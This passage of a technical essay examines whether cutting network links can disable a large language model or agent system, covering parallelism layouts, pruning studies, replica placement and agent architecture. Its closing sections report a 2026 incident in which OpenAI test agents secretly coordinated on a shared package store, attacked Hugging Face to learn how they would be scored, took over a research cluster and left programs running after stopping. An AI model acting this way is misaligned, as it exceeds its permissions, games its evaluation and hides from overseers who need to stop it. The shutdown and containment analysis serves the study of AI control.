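*DeepSeek-V4* also gives the bandwidth required, which is one gigabyte per second for every 6.1 trillion operations per second that the GPU performs. At 0.25 gigabytes per second, a gigabit line could keep up with about 1.5 trillion operations per second, or half a per cent of the A100's maximum. Ordinary internet lines are therefore far too slow, though a company's own fibre between sites might be fast enough.

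Faster lines and smaller messages do not remove the delay. Liu and colleagues developed EchoMoE, a technique that sends only a compressed version of the change in a token's row since an earlier layer. For a small model from the Qwen3 family, it cut traffic between servers by 58% but lowered average test scores by 3.8 percentage points. On slow Ethernet it made the system up to 2.38 times as fast, and the team presents it as a step towards running such models over long distances. But each layer still requires a dispatch and a combine, and the 116 rounds of DeepSeek-V3 would still take 11.6 seconds at 100 ms each. Consistent with this, on a fast network EchoMoE shortened the processing of prompts, where large amounts of data move at once, by 23%, but the generation of each token by only 7%.

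In practice, tensor parallelism stays inside a server or rack, expert parallelism stays inside a data centre, and only pipelines stretch across continents. Longer distances are physically possible for the first two. Two buildings 50 kilometres apart have a delay of about 0.25 ms each way, so 160 exchanges would take 40 ms, and the network alone would still allow 25 tokens per second. Tensor parallelism could even run between continents if speed didn't matter. The network delay for 100,000 tokens would total 18 or 19 days, compared with a little over eight hours for the pipeline. Operators avoid such layouts because expensive GPUs would spend nearly all their time waiting.

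A failed link between two continents is therefore very unlikely to separate the slices of a layer. If it splits a single copy of a model, it almost certainly splits a pipeline.

### Layouts that combine the three

Large systems usually combine several kinds of division. Narayanan and colleagues ran training steps for a model with a trillion weights and 128 layers on 3,072 GPUs. They split each layer over the eight GPUs of one server and connected 64 servers in a pipeline, so each server held two layers and each GPU held an eighth of each layer. One copy of the model used 512 GPUs (8 × 64). The cluster held six copies, which processed different parts of the training data, an arrangement called data parallelism.

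The effect of a cut on this cluster depends on which links are lost. Losing the links inside one server would leave each of its eight GPUs with an eighth of two layers. A cut between two neighbouring servers in a pipeline would leave some layers on one side and the rest on the other. A cut between two of the six groups would leave complete copies of the model on both sides.

DeepSeek relies mainly on expert parallelism to answer users. In each layer of its model, a router chooses among many experts for each token, and all tokens also use one shared expert. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two kinds of unit. One has 32 GPUs, each holding nine selectable experts per layer, and the other has 144 GPUs, each holding two. Every GPU also holds the shared expert. Both units have room for 288 selectable experts per layer, which covers the model's 256 and 32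 duplicates of busy ones. Both are smaller than the 320-GPU arrangement that Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mention.

If a cut splits either unit down the middle, each half has 144 places for experts. Assuming the 32 duplicates are of 32 different experts, each half has between 112 and 144 of the 256 experts in a layer, depending on how many duplicates are on the same side as their originals. Neither half has all the experts, although each GPU has all the attention weights and either half has enough memory to hold the whole model at 8 bits. The layout is probably still current, since *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the newer models run on largely the same inference software as V3.

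The 32-GPU unit reads prompts, a phase called prefill, and the 144-GPU unit generates the output, a phase called decoding. Prefill handles thousands of tokens at once, so a smaller group is enough to keep its GPUs busy. When a prefill unit finishes, it sends its attention cache to a decoding unit, which continues from there.

Each of these two units holds every expert and all the attention weights, so each has a complete copy of the model. The two phases also use the same layers, as Zhang and colleagues note. A cut between the units stops one from receiving prompts and the other from writing answers, but either could do both jobs, more slowly, if its operator had set up the software for it.

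This handover also works better over long distances than tensor or expert parallelism, because it happens once per prompt, not for every layer of every token. The formula for LLaMA 3-70B gives a cache of 2.7 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. Sending it over a gigabit line would take about 22 seconds, after which the generating side could finish that answer without the link.

Some newer systems, such as those described by Zhang et al. and Li et al., run all the attention steps on one group of machines and all the experts on another. The attention machines hold the caches and keep track of the conversations. The expert machines process the rows they receive and return the results, storing nothing about any conversation. Operators can enlarge either group without the other, and each expert machine can serve many attention machines at once.

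Here a cut between the two groups leaves two incomplete halves. The attention side has the users' text, the caches and the attention step of every layer, but no experts to run between attention steps. The expert side has most of the model's weights but cannot use them, because it receives no rows and has no attention weights to produce its own. The effect of a cut that divides both groups is harder to predict. Every attention machine in Li and colleagues' system holds the full attention weights, so both sides would keep those, but each would have only the experts on its own machines. The system also uses tensor parallelism to split the few ordinary feed-forward layers at the start of DeepSeek-V3 across groups of four accelerators, and it runs several such groups. A side without a complete group of four could not finish the first layer, however many experts it had.

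## What an incomplete model can still do

Premise 2 is that an incomplete model cannot do the work. Researchers have tested something close to this for years, though seldom to study network cuts. They delete parts of a finished model either to reduce the computing resources it needs, which engineers call pruning, or to learn what each part contributes. Many of these models kept working, a few of them almost as well as before.

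### How a signal gets past a missing layer

A layer calculates a change and adds it to the row of numbers it receives, instead of replacing the row. Engineers call this a residual connection.

Suppose a row of two numbers, (10, 4), enters a layer. The layer calculates a change of (1, −2), adds this to the input, and passes on (11, 2). If the layer is missing and the software skips it, the next layer receives (10, 4) instead, which is close enough that it can still calculate a roughly suitable change. Without the residual connection, the next layer would normally receive (1, −2), so (10, 4) would be very different from the inputs it received in training.

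The residual connection is only arithmetic, though, and doesn't move data between machines. If the machine holding layers 11 to 20 drops out, some program still has to send the row from the machine holding layer 10 to the one holding layer 21, and those two machines need a link.

### Removing layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight small language models, without retraining them. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and had between 12 and 48 layers. On ordinary text, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, measured by how often the two models' first choice of token agreed. Models with more layers lost less accuracy. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined a model's predictions.

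Each deletion removed only 2% to 8% of a model's layers, so the damage was light, but its effects add up over a long text. If two models agree on 95% of tokens, and each token is an independent trial, there is about an even chance that their texts will have diverged within 14 tokens. A different word is not always a worse one, but a score for single tokens is a poor guide to whether a page of output makes sense.

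*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested larger gaps by skipping a progressively wider block of layers in the middle of the 32-layer LLaMA 2-7B. Scores declined gradually. The first and last few layers mattered far more than those in the middle, and scores fell sooner on mathematics than on common-sense questions.

One variation of the experiment replaced the missing block with repeats of the model's middle layer. This did more harm than skipping the block, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. A machine that holds layers 1 to 20 is therefore unlikely to make up for the loss of layers 21 to 40 by running some of its own layers again.

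Which layers are removed can matter as much as how many. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of removing up to a third of the layers of LLaMA 2-13B. One cuts off the end of the model, and the other keeps the last layer and removes the ones just before it. The table gives scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25.

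| Layers kept | MMLU, end cut off | MMLU, last layer kept | HellaSwag, end cut off | HellaSwag, last layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.4 | 55.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 90% | 54.8 | 27.1 | 71.3 | 78.1 |
| 75% | 53.2 | 25.2 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| 66% | 51.8 | 19.1 | 46.8 | 50.0 |

The 13B model lost less than four points on MMLU when the last third of its layers was removed. When the last layer was kept, however, removing a tenth of the layers lowered its score almost to the level of guessing. Tyukin and colleagues suspect that the last layer works poorly on the altered input it receives. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model did better on HellaSwag with its last layer than without it. The smaller LLaMA 2-7B also still scored 40.7 on MMLU with the last layer kept and a third of the layers removed. The damaged 13B model's score of 19.1 is worse than guessing, which suggests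 that it was biased towards wrong letters and had not simply lost the answers.

### Short answers and long reasoning

Multiple-choice tests make a damaged model look better than it is, because it only has to rank a few given options. Newer studies also test long written answers, where the damage shows much earlier.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score fell slowly as more layers were removed, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The intact model does better when it can reason at greater length, but this hardly helped once two or three layers were missing.

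In the transcripts, s1.1-7B with one layer removed correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then wrote the same sentence about 17 over and over. In other cases it reached a candidate answer and kept expressing doubt about it.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that repetition was only part of the problem. They removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming, although the text stayed fluent and summaries of news articles mostly remained good. One damaged model set up a word problem about chickens correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Others closed a square bracket with a round one, which is enough to stop a program from running.

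An early mistake spoils everything the model writes after it, and a long task gives the model more chances to make one. The same damaged model might therefore sort emails tolerably well but be hopeless at writing software, so judging premise 2 requires specifying what "the work" is. These tests also used small models. Larger models with more layers may withstand the loss of a few layers better if the trend that Lad and colleagues saw continues, but that is an extrapolation.

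### A model spread over radios

In the studies so far, researchers deleted layers from a model that ran as a whole. In *JARVIS* (2024), Sirera Perelló, Groen and colleagues first split the model across machines, spreading the 18 layers of Google's Gemma 2B over 18 radio nodes in an emulator of wireless networks. The intended users were soldiers in the field. The user's device held the vocabulary tables and the first and last layers, and each of the other layers could sit on a different node.

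When a node fails, JARVIS sends the activations on to the next one, and the residual connection carries them past the missing layers. The researchers asked the model what to do in Barcelona. Without layer 2, it still listed the Sagrada Família and Park Güell. Without layers 1 and 8, it wrote fluently but nonsensically about "the best city in Barcelona". Without layers 11 and 18, it produced word fragments such as "effe effe effe".

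The effects of removing layers did not simply add up. Sirera Perelló and colleagues reported that removing layer 1 alone led to gibberish, but removing layers 1 and 8 together led to fluent nonsense. In their multiple-choice tests, where they removed at most two layers, Gemma 7B had fewer harmful combinations than Gemma 2B.

JARVIS comes closer to a network failure than the other layer experiments, and it shows that besides its weights, a fragment needs a way to skip missing nodes. In the version the team tested, a person had to edit a list of nodes and run a script before the system would skip one. The team planned a version in which each node can contact the next two and skips the first if it does not respond. Such a system could bridge one missing node but not two in a row. If a cut separates nodes 2 to 9 from nodes 10 to 17, node 9 cannot reach either of the next two nodes.

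### Losing experts

When some of its experts are unavailable, a mixture-of-experts model can keep running by using the next best ones. A fragment with half of DeepSeek-V3's experts would have to do this for practically every token. How much worse its output would be depends on how good the substitutes are.

Li and colleagues measured this for ReviveMoE, their system for keeping a model running after a hardware failure. They blocked a share of DeepSeek-V3's experts, the same numbers in every layer. In one series they blocked evenly spaced experts, such as every second one. In the other, a worst case, they blocked the experts that the model used most for the test in question. The table gives the average score over ten tests, in per cent, and the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to work out in writing.

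| Experts lost | Average, evenly spaced | Average, most used | GSM8K, evenly spaced | GSM8K, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1/32 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 1/8 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| 1/4 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/2 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 11.1 |

Removing one expert in 32 made almost no difference. With every second expert removed, the model still solved more than half of the school problems, down from 64%, and its MMLU score fell only from 84.5 to 79.1. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence against premise 2, because half the experts hold nearly half of the model's weights.

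A cut through the middle of a DeepSeek unit would probably resemble the evenly spaced series more than the worst case. Load balancing spreads the busiest experts over the GPUs, so each side should keep a fair share of them. But the test averages overstate what the incomplete model can do. Nine of the ten tests are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses would score 50 on the two that offer only two options. None of the ten requires thousands of tokens of reasoning.

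A second line of research makes the result harder to interpret. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a handful of experts matter far more than the rest. Removing 10 of the 15,677 experts they counted in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, lowered its average score on five demanding tests of science, mathematics and programming from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing experts at random left the average at 75.5.

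The ten experts produce unusually large outputs, which create enormous values in the rows of numbers passed from layer to layer. Later attention steps rely on these values to focus on certain tokens, called attention sinks. Without the experts, the sinks collapse, and attention is misdirected even in layers that lost no experts.

The damage was smaller on easier tests. Removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts lowered its average score on nine tests from 70.2 to 55.0. The model still scored 56 on MMLU, well above guessing, but its GSM8K score fell from 89.6 to 42.4.

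These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who blocked every second expert in DeepSeek-V3 and found that the model kept working. If DeepSeek-V3 has ten super experts in the same places as DeepSeek-R1, and each had an even chance of being in the blocked half, the chance that none of them was blocked is about one in a thousand. The choice of tests may explain some of the discrepancy. Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1 failed every AIME problem but still predicted ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 3.3 to 5.2.

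Another possible explanation is that some of the ten experts may be shared experts, which process every token. Su and colleagues seem to have counted these, because their total of 15,677 is 257 for each of the model's 61 layers, one more than the 256 that the router chooses from. Li and colleagues never blocked shared experts, and in DeepSeek's layout every GPU has them. Someone would have to run both sets of tests on the same damaged model to settle this. A fragment with half the experts can probably answer simple questions, but whether it can reason at length is not yet known.

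An operator who knows in advance which experts will remain can do better. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) describes how to search for the best experts to keep, then merge weights from the discarded experts into the ones kept. With only two experts left per layer, the model matched or beat the full version on five of the test sets. But a fragment cannot do this merging after a cut, because the weights it needs are on the other side.

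### Missing slices of every layer

Published tests of a model running with a tensor-parallel slice missing are hard to find. Engineers normally avoid the situation. When one accelerator in a tensor-parallel group fails, Li and colleagues' system sends the work to a complete group, and *AnchorTP* (2025) describes a system that redivides the whole model among the remaining GPUs.

A machine with half of every layer has half the attention heads and half of each feed-forward step. Thanks to the residual connection, it could add its partial results to the row and continue, if its software did not wait for the other half. Lad and colleagues cite pruning research in which a model did nearly as well without about 70% of its attention heads, or without about 20% of its feed-forward steps. This suggests that losing half the heads might be tolerable, but losing half of every feed-forward step goes well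 beyond that 20%.

Researchers in such studies also choose the least important parts to remove, whereas losing a slice removes whatever was in it. The machine may also lack half of the vocabulary table. Such a fragment is probably useless, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### When half the model is gone

Most of these experiments removed a third of a model or less, and often the parts that mattered least. In a few that went further, Li and colleagues blocked up to half of the experts, the search for the best experts kept as few as two per layer, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues widened their gap from the middle outwards until it covered most of the layers. Even then, the remaining parts could still exchange data. A network cut is very different from deleting three layers out of 36. It may remove half of the model at once, such as layers 21 to 40, regardless of which half is more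 important, and it also separates surviving parts that are on different sides.

In the earlier example of LLaMA 2-13B split into two pipeline stages, the second machine lacks the model's first 20 layers. Losing the first layer alone is enough to ruin the output, so this half is useless for the model's normal work, even if someone supplies the vocabulary table.

The first machine needs only an output table to turn its activations into words of some kind. That table's 32,000 × 5,120 weights take up about 330 megabytes, or just over 1% of the model. An operator could easily store a copy on the first machine, and in Petals the user's computer already has one.

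With that table, the first machine would have a model like the one Tyukin and colleagues made by removing the final layers, but with 50% of the layers instead of 66%. Their model did well on MMLU but lost more than half of its lead over guessing on HellaSwag. Lad and colleagues applied the output table after every layer of their models to see when a prediction formed, and found very little progress in the first half. So by layer 20, the front half of a pipeline has probably extracted a good deal of information about the text but can still produce almost no sensible output.

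Training can affect how well a model tolerates missing parts. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the model learns not to depend on any one of them. Lad and colleagues suspect this is one reason GPT-2 withstood missing layers better than Pythia. They also suggest that GPT-2's smaller layers may have helped, because each deletion removed less. Sun, Pickett and colleagues mention other researchers who shuffled the order of a model's layers during training to make it sturdier.

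The most relevant method for a pipeline is early exit, which lets a model stop at an intermediate layer when a token is easy to predict. If its makers train it to produce usable text from layer 20, the first machine, with its spare output table, has a working model half as deep as the original. This design would deliberately make premise 2 false. None of these methods comes with a test in which half the machines are lost, and the GPT-2 evidence covers only the loss of a single layer.

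A fragment may also store a smaller, complete model. Some operators already keep one beside the large model to draft tokens that the large model then checks. Tyukin and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaMA 2 on the same four tests, so their figures allow a direct comparison.

| Model | Approximate weights | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, complete | 7 billion | 54.3 | 46.6 |
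| LLaMA 2-13B, last 10% of layers cut off | 12 billion | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| LLaMA 2-13B, last third cut off | 9 billion | 45.4 | 51.8 |

The complete small model had a slightly higher average score than a large one that kept 90% of its layers, and it clearly beat the one that had lost a third. On MMLU alone, however, the damaged large models scored higher. At 4 bits per weight, LLaMA 2-7B takes up about 3.5 GB, which fits on a phone. Keeping a small complete model on each side is a safer way to make a service survive a cut than trying to run half a large one. Anyone who hopes a cut will leave nothing usable may have more reason to worry about small complete models than about the pieces of the large one.

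### Retraining what is left

A model that has lost some of its layers can regain some of its ability with further training. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained each one on answers that the intact version had written. They did this on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution.

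The researchers then made the task as easy as they could by training the damaged models on GSM8K's practice problems before testing them on that benchmark.

| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral 7B recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. Wang and colleagues also found that recovery was limited on long reasoning. Even after they retrained damaged models on up to 10,000 worked examples, the gap to the intact model widened as the models got more room to reason. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that retraining helped when they had skipped a few layers but did harm when they had skipped many.

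Minitron is the case closest to a cut down the middle. It is a public model made from Llama 3.1 8B by removing half of its layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as teacher. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it somewhat further, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half the unpruned model's score. They call this result only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own models in several ways, and its makers reported better results after more training on mathematics and code.

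A large fragment could have enough computing power for the training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 4 billion weights and 94 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. One A100 at half its maximum speed would take five and a half months, and 160 of them would take about a day. The text would fit in roughly 400 GB of storage. A teacher model would be harder to get, because Shrestha and colleagues' method and Minitron's both depend on the intact model. A fragment could use these methods only if someone had saved enough of that model's output on its side before the cut. It could instead train on ordinary text, or on worked examples from other sources, if it had any stored.

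## Complete copies, and where the cut falls

After a network cut, a fragment lacks a part of the model only if no machine on its side holds that part. Whether the cut separates parts that need each other rather than whole copies (Premise 3) therefore depends on how many copies exist and where the operator put them.

### When a fragment is complete

A fragment can run the model if it holds at least one copy of every part and has links that can connect them. The parts don't have to come from the same instance. Suppose an operator splits LLaMA 2-13B into ten stages of four layers each and runs several instances of it, and a cut then disconnects half of the machines. If the remaining machines include stage 1 from one instance, stage 2 from another, and so on up to stage 10, together they hold the whole model.

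The chance of this is easy to calculate if the copies fall at random. Let n be the number of parts and r the number of copies of each part, and suppose that every copy is equally likely to end up on either side, whatever happens to the others. All r copies of a given part land on the far side with probability (1/2)^r, or 2^(−r). The near side therefore has at least one copy of that part with probability 1 − 2^(−r), and it has all n parts with probability

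(1 − 2^(−r))^n

With ten parts and three copies of each, this is (7/8)^10, or about 26%.

But the inference is about every fragment, so it also matters how often at least one side is complete. Both sides have a given part unless all its copies land on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × 2^(−r) = 2^(1−r). Both sides are complete with probability (1 − 2^(1−r))^n. Adding each side's chance of being complete and subtracting this overlap gives the last column of the table, which is for ten parts.

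| Copies of each part | A given side is complete | Both sides are complete | At least one side is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 5.6% | 47% |
| 5 | 73% | 52% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 99.99% |

With a single copy of each part, a random cut almost always leaves both sides incomplete. With three copies, the chance that at least one side still has a working model is about even, and with five, at least one side probably will.

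Each time the number of parts in a model doubles, one extra copy of each part keeps a side's chance of being complete about the same. With 256 parts, a side has a 0.03% chance of being complete if there are five copies of each part, and a 78% chance if there are ten.

Cuts often divide the machines unevenly. If each copy has a probability p of being on the near side, (1 − p)^r replaces 2^(−r) in the formula. Suppose nine tenths of the machines are on one side, again with ten parts and three copies of each. The large side is then complete 99% of the time, while the small side has about two chances in a million of being complete. So a cut that isolates a few machines is likely to leave those machines useless and the rest of the system intact.

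Even a fragment that has every part of the model may stop at first. Zhang and colleagues explain that many systems tie each expert permanently to one machine, and the communication software treats the machines as a fixed group and aborts if any machine disappears. Their system looks up which machine holds an expert each time it needs one, so it can switch to a spare copy. The parts also have to fit together. Layers 1 to 20 from one version of a model won't work properly with layers 21 to 40 from a version that has had further training, and slices of a single layer need faster links than pipeline stages do.

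### Scattered copies and whole copies

The formula's weakest assumption is that each copy ends up on one side of the cut independently of the others. Machines in a rack share switches, and racks in a building share the fibre that leaves it, so a cut usually puts whole groups of machines on the same side. Whether a side has a complete copy then depends on which parts each group holds.

If thirty machines hold three copies of each of the ten stages, the effect of a cut depends on how the operator spreads the copies over three sites. If the copies are scattered at random and a cut divides the machines evenly, each side has the 26% chance calculated above of being complete. If each site holds one complete set of stages, a cut between sites always leaves every side complete. But if the first site holds all the copies of stages 1 to 3, the second all the copies of stages 4 to 6 and the third all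 the rest, a cut between sites never leaves any side complete.

Keeping a whole copy of the model at each of three sites also helps when the cut runs through a site. If the cut splits the first site, the second and third still have complete models. To leave no complete copy, the cut would have to split all three sites at once, and even then the pieces on one side might together form a complete model.

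Operators keep all the parts of an instance together because tensor and expert parallelism are too slow over long distances to give fast answers. So when an operator runs a model at several sites, each site normally needs all the parts. This makes premise 3 false for most cuts between sites, even if nobody designed the system with such a cut in mind.

Exceptions include an operator with only one instance, or one that has spread a pipeline over several sites because no single site had enough memory. The volunteer network Petals comes fairly close to the random scattering in the formula, because its servers are wherever the volunteers live. If the links across the Atlantic failed, each side would have only the layers that its own volunteers host.

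Premise 3 is more often true inside a data centre. For example, if the network is cut between the attention machines and the expert machines, extra copies of the experts don't help. The model keeps running only if there is a second full set of both kinds of machine that the cut doesn't affect.

### Services with many instances

A company with millions of users needs many instances of its model, since each one can handle only so many conversations at once. In DeepSeek's layout, a group of 144 GPUs for generating text holds a complete copy of the model, and a bigger service needs more of these groups. Unlike copies being trained together, instances that answer different users don't have to exchange messages. The operator can therefore place them in different regions, close to the users or wherever power and hardware are available.

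Second Thoughts published the blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* in the weeks after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive in 2023. It tries to count the systems someone would have to switch off to stop GPT-4, starting with ChatGPT and the separate services through which software developers used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and customised versions. With data centres around the world, the post estimates, there might be dozens of these systems. Microsoft also ran its own GPT-4 services, so a second company would have to take part. Both companies probably also had experimental instances that weren't on any central list.

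This sketch comes from an outside commentator and its details are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any model that several organisations run at several sites. Such a service has no single plug to pull, as Axios says, because many groups of machines each hold the whole model. If the model needed all its machines at once, disconnecting any one of them would stop it.

Users may be unable to reach any instance, however many are running. A request to a chatbot goes from the user's device through an internet provider to the company's servers, which check the user's account and pass the request to an instance with spare capacity. If any step fails, the user gets an error message, even though the accelerators still hold all the weights and could answer if the request arrived. The website may also load normally when the instances behind it are down.

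Both failures leave users without an answer, but they are very different for someone trying to stop the model. An unreachable model needs no repair and can carry on as soon as the link comes back or someone finds another route to it. An instance that has lost the accelerators holding part of its weights has to reload those weights first.

A fragment with a complete model may also lack other things the service needs. If the customer accounts and saved conversations are on the far side of a cut, the near side can run the model but cannot check who is asking or continue last week's chat. The model doesn't need an account database to produce text, so the company could choose to let people use it without logging in.

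### The model, the control program and the tools

So far the cut has run through a model, between copies of it, or between a model and its users. Many AI systems have other parts as well. An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or booking a trip. The model only reads and writes tokens, so the agent also needs a control program, which sends text to the model and acts on the reply, and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

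Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a column in a spreadsheet.

1. The control program sends the model the request, together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a command that would open the file.
3. The control program passes the command to a tool, which runs it and returns the contents of the file.
4. The control program adds those contents to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
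5. The model writes the total, and the control program shows it to the user.

A longer task repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes thousands of times. The three components are often on different machines. When someone uses a coding agent on a laptop, the control program and files are usually on the laptop, and the model is in a data centre. Companies that test agents tend to put the tools in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that executes the model's actions.

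The effect of a cut depends on which of these links it breaks.

| Link lost | Effect |
|---|---|
| Control program to model | The agent stops, because nothing chooses the next step. |
| Control program to tools | The model can still produce text, but its commands have no effect. |
| Agent to user | The agent carries on until it finishes or needs an answer. |
| Agent to other agents | Each agent carries on with its own task. |

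The cut in the first row comes closest to leaving useless parts. Without a model, the control program is ordinary software with nothing to do, and the model receives no more text from it. But neither is damaged. The same model instance may keep serving thousands of other users, and the agent can resume once the link returns if the control program has kept the text so far. If the control program can reach a different model, it may be able to continue with that one immediately. Commands the agent has already started can also keep running in the sandbox after the agent stops.

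Some products deliberately break the link between a model and its tools. Axios describes "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft, which blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, without knowing where the model's weights are.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two detailed reports describe how a large group of agents at OpenAI lost many of these links one after another in July 2026.

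OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI would score their work.

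Many of the agents had tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

Each of the 1,200 agents was a separate series of requests to a complete model, with its own conversation history and sandbox. Judging by 1,196 transcripts that METR examined, about 90% of the agents used an internal research model and about 10% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. The agents did not each have their own copy of the weights, because one instance can work on many conversations at once. The batch of 2,048 conversations calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3 would have had room for all of them.

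According to OpenAI's report, each run had its own container, a closed-off environment inside a larger machine, where the model could use a command line, the programming language Python and a browser, and could install software. The containers were in OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI controlled their network access separately. The report does not describe the machines that held the weights or how they connected to the containers. The weights were presumably elsewhere, since the containers existed to execute the model's actions.

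METR explains that the containers sometimes crashed and reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board untouched. Some agents began to store backups of their notes on the board. A reset erased an agent's recent work but did not harm the model.

#### Cutting the agents off from each other

OpenAI had already broken the link between agents once, as a side effect of a repair. Agents in earlier runs had been using the package store as a message board since May, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it and made it unavailable. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents in the new runs were leaving one another messages again. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents within three hours of the first message on what became the main board.

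The agents could run without the board. They found it while they were already working on their tasks, and without it each would still have had the model and its tools, but not the help of the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments an agent gave up its chance of completing its own task to gather information for the rest. METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Separating agents may therefore make a group much less capable, but each agent keeps working.

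The system faced a harsher test at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a shared deadline, METR thinks some outside process shut them down, but it does not know what the process was or why it did so.

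Activity on the board dropped sharply, partly because the attack had also revealed nothing useful about the scoring, but the remaining agents continued. On 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the work, and by the end of that day at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. Other agents found the board after that and adopted the same method.

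After the eleven coordinators were lost, every remaining agent still had a complete model to call on. If the coordinators had been layers of a model, losing them would have left the other layers unable to produce sensible text. Newcomers could learn what the group had been doing from the messages on the board, which served as a kind of shared memory and outlasted the agents that wrote on it.

A few agents also left small background programs in their sandboxes that sent messages to the board after the agents had finished their tasks and stopped. These programs don't need a model, so losing the link to the model would not stop them.

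#### Cutting the agents off from their target

On 13 July Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems. It also got the cloud company Modal to close off a customer's sandbox that the agents had been using. This broke links to tools and targets, but the agents kept running. One found that its access key no longer worked and reported this on the board. Another received error 503, which a server sends when it is temporarily unable to handle requests. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

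Hugging Face could not have told from its side which agents were still running, because those that had stopped on 12 July and those it locked out on 13 July all received nothing more from its servers.

The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not end the incident. OpenAI says that between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

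#### What stopped them

A security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. According to OpenAI's timeline, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and had blocked all new ones by 20 July. Stopping the runs ended the agents directly, whether or not they could still exchange messages. In the first hours of 20 July, staff also disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used as message boards. OpenAI then blocked outgoing network traffic from the sandboxes.

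The network measures stopped any agent still running from reaching other agents or outside systems, but they left the model available to anyone at OpenAI who started another run. OpenAI restricted that access separately. By 23 July it had reports that all work using the family of research models had shut down, and it had locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and other models derived from it. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys.

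GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about one in ten of the agents on the board, needed no such treatment. Its agents stopped when the test runs ended. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, so customers could keep using the model.

The research models took longer to find. On 29 July, six days after the reports that everything had shut down, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. Second Thoughts had described a hypothetical overlooked instance of GPT-4 like this one, although here a single company was searching for its own models on its own machines.

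## How a broken system is repaired

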